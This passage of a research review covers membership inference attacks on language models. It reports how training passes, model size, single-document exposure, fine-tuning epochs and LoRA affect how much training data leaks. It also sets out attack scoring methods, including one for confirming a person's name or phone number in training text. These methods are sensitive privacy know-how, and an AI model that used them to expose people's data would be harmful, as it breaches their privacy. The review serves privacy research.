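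When Hayes and colleagues instead gave every model the same 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more at each false-positive rate they measured, so capability and leakage rose together in this setting. A developer who makes a model larger can therefore expect more leakage if the dataset stays fixed, but not necessarily if the dataset grows too.

The amount of data had a less regular effect. Among models with 140 million parameters trained for one pass over their data, AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 with much smaller or larger collections. The smallest collection had 50,000 texts, or about 390 updates at a batch size of 128, so that model had barely begun to learn. With 10 million texts, each text was a tiny share of the training. This rise and fall resembles the curve Duan and colleagues found across checkpoints.

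Repeated passes raised the AUC much more than any change in size did:

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC after first pass | AUC after last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 | 0.620 (1 pass) |
| 44 million | 1.1 million | 0.628 | 0.744 (2 passes) |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.573 | 0.797 (10 passes) |
| 140 million | 0.52 million | 0.604 | nearly 1 (13 or more passes) |

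The first two rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because both models have the same size and number of updates. Training on half as many texts, twice each, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. But Hayes and colleagues don't report held-out losses for these two models, so the models may not be equally capable.

A model at the end of a short run and an early checkpoint of a longer run can leak different amounts even when both have seen each text equally often. The attack on the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.573 after the first of ten passes, but about 0.68 when the model was trained for only one pass. Hayes and colleagues think the learning rate explains the difference, because it had fallen to its minimum by the end of the one-pass run but was still high after the first pass of the ten-pass run.

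At very low false-positive rates, LiRA sometimes caught fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones, so its success there did not follow the AUC. In the image classifier that Rahmani and colleagues attacked, by contrast, the share of members caught at low false-positive rates rose at every checkpoint. Hayes and colleagues do not explain the decreases, but small errors in LiRA's fitted bell curves matter most at these rates.

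LiRA's most confident guesses were also often wrong. After one pass, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores were not members. Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the model would reproduce any of the correctly identified texts, and found that a text could be detectable but still hard to extract. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would need to prompt the model with the first 50 tokens more than 230,000 times to have a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

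### What one exposure does

A more recent experiment measured the effect of a single document directly. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, studied OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Its developers first trained it on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate to zero. Banaei and colleagues repeated that last stage with a small change:

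1. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty.
2. They flipped a coin for each pair, inserted one document into the training data and held the other out.
3. They trained on the official data in the official order, replacing only about 0.1% of the tokens.
4. They compared the result with the developers' own model, which had seen the same data except for the replacements.

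Training once on documents the model had not seen before raised their average log-probability per token by 0.022 more than that of their held-out partners, an increase of about 2% in each token's probability. Held-out scientific papers gained 0.042 per token because the model had trained on other papers, almost twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training data itself. Like the image classifiers early in training, the model learned more about what many records share than about what is specific to one.

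An attacker who had the developers' model for comparison would reach an AUC of 0.767 but identify only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If members' and non-members' scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would imply a true-positive rate of about 10%. The shortfall comes at least partly from applying one threshold to all sources, because scientific papers gain more from spillover than other texts and so produce many of the false positives. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the true-positive rate to 16.5%, and adjusting for how predictable each token was brought it to 31.4%.

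No real attacker would have a reference model that differs from the target only in the documents under test. But a reference model trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the attack's AUC advantage over chance. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5. Weak attacks, as well as weak traces of the training data, may therefore explain much of the earlier failure on pretrained models.

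The traces grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the attack began to detect most of them at a 1% false-positive rate between four and eight exposures. The traces also faded as training continued, and documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Hayes and colleagues likewise found that texts seen late in training were easier to detect.

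After the 50-billion-token stage, Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official instruction-following training, which included reinforcement learning. Afterward, 89% of the average effect of insertion remained. Safety or instruction training therefore shouldn't be expected to remove membership information left by pretraining.

Weak evidence about single documents can add up. With 20 documents pooled on each side, the AUC reached 0.99. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that attacks on language models work only when the attacker can combine evidence from several documents. A publisher asking whether a developer used its archive is therefore in a much better position than a person asking about one letter, if the publisher has comparable texts the developer did not use.

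These experiments used models that are small by current standards. Hayes and colleagues and Banaei and colleagues stopped at about 1 billion parameters, and the 12-billion-parameter Pythia dates from 2023. Banaei and colleagues also inserted their documents late in training and aligned them with the start of the model's context window, which makes detection easier. Outsiders can't repeat such experiments on models whose training data are secret, so nobody has shown how much information leaks from a single exposure to a document in today's largest models.

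### Fine-tuning by epoch

Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, can cause leakage within a single epoch. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports an attack on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, after each of three epochs of fine-tuning on news articles. The attack's AUC rose from 0.895 after the first epoch to 0.957 after the third, and the gap between training and test loss widened with every epoch. These figures come from one run, tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

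The attack uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. A training step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so a token at 5% gets 19 times the push of a token at 95%. Members therefore receive the strongest push where the model is wrong. For each token the model fails to predict, the attacker compares the log-probability before and after fine-tuning, then divides the total increase by the total decrease. A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the text.

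After one epoch of fine-tuning, the model has trained on each article once, as it has on most texts after pretraining. Yet the attack on GPT-2-XL did far better than LiRA did on any of Hayes and colleagues' one-pass models, so the number of updates alone can't explain the difference. Pretraining gives the model a head start, and the attacker has access to the original model. The small dataset also matters because it leaves little later training to overwrite what the model learned from each article.

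"Early in training" should therefore refer to how much lasting effect a record has had on the model, not to the first epoch. By that measure, a pretrained model can still be early in training for most of its documents after trillions of tokens, while a fine-tuned model can pass that stage within an epoch.

Stopping training at the lowest validation loss doesn't prevent this leakage. Ilić and colleagues used that checkpoint in their main experiments, and the attack detected 82.6% of members at a 1% FPR when they fine-tuned all the parameters of the smallest GPT-2 on news articles. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, it detected 1.5%. For Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, it detected 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA.

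Ilić and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method matters more than model size. But they don't report how much each method lowered held-out loss. If LoRA also learned less from the articles, part of its advantage would disappear in a comparison at equal loss, as happens with image classifiers that have not fitted their data. A fair test would stop full fine-tuning when its held-out loss matches the LoRA model's, then attack both models.

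A different kind of language model shows similar leakage after fine-tuning. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) tested a 0.6-billion-parameter model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. After five epochs of fine-tuning on 1,000 texts, an attack with access to the model's internals had an average AUC of 0.878 across six kinds of text. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by 2.2 to 2.75 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) on members and by 1.4 to 2.1 on non-members, so most of the improvement was still common to both groups. The attacker's classifier learned from labelled members and non-members, so it may also have picked up differences between the two sets of texts that were unrelated to the model's training.

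### Model size and personal details

The effect of model size can change during fine-tuning. In *EL-MIA*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025) trained five Pythia models for four epochs on texts containing personal details such as names and phone numbers. Their attacker knows the whole sentence except for one detail and wants to check a guess, such as whether the missing name is "John Doe".

The attacker computes the probability of the guess $e$ in the sentence $S$ and compares it with the average for $N$ other values of the same type:

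$$\log P(e \mid S) - \log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(e'_i \mid S)\right).$$

Satvaty and colleagues used five alternatives. Their best version scores the words that follow the guess, since a model that has memorised the sentence will continue it more confidently when the right name is in place. These are its results after one epoch:

| Parameters | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.556 | 7.8% |
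| 410 million | 0.584 | 8.8% |
| 1 billion | 0.622 | 11.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.612 | 10.8% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.607 | 9.9% |

The 1-billion-parameter model was the most exposed after each of the first two epochs. Leakage from the larger models rose sharply between the second and third epochs, and by the fourth, the larger the model, the more it leaked. Researchers who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that the largest model was safer than the mid-sized one.

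Satvaty and colleagues suggest that the mid-sized model had already begun to overfit while the largest ones had not yet specialised. This is a guess, because they don't report held-out loss for each checkpoint. The three largest models also differ so little after one epoch that another run might change their order.

The choice of non-members affected the AUC here too. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 0.636 when the false values had never appeared in the fine-tuning data and 0.606 when they had appeared in other sentences. Some of the attack's success in the easier test therefore came from detecting that a name was in the data, rather than from linking it to the right sentence.
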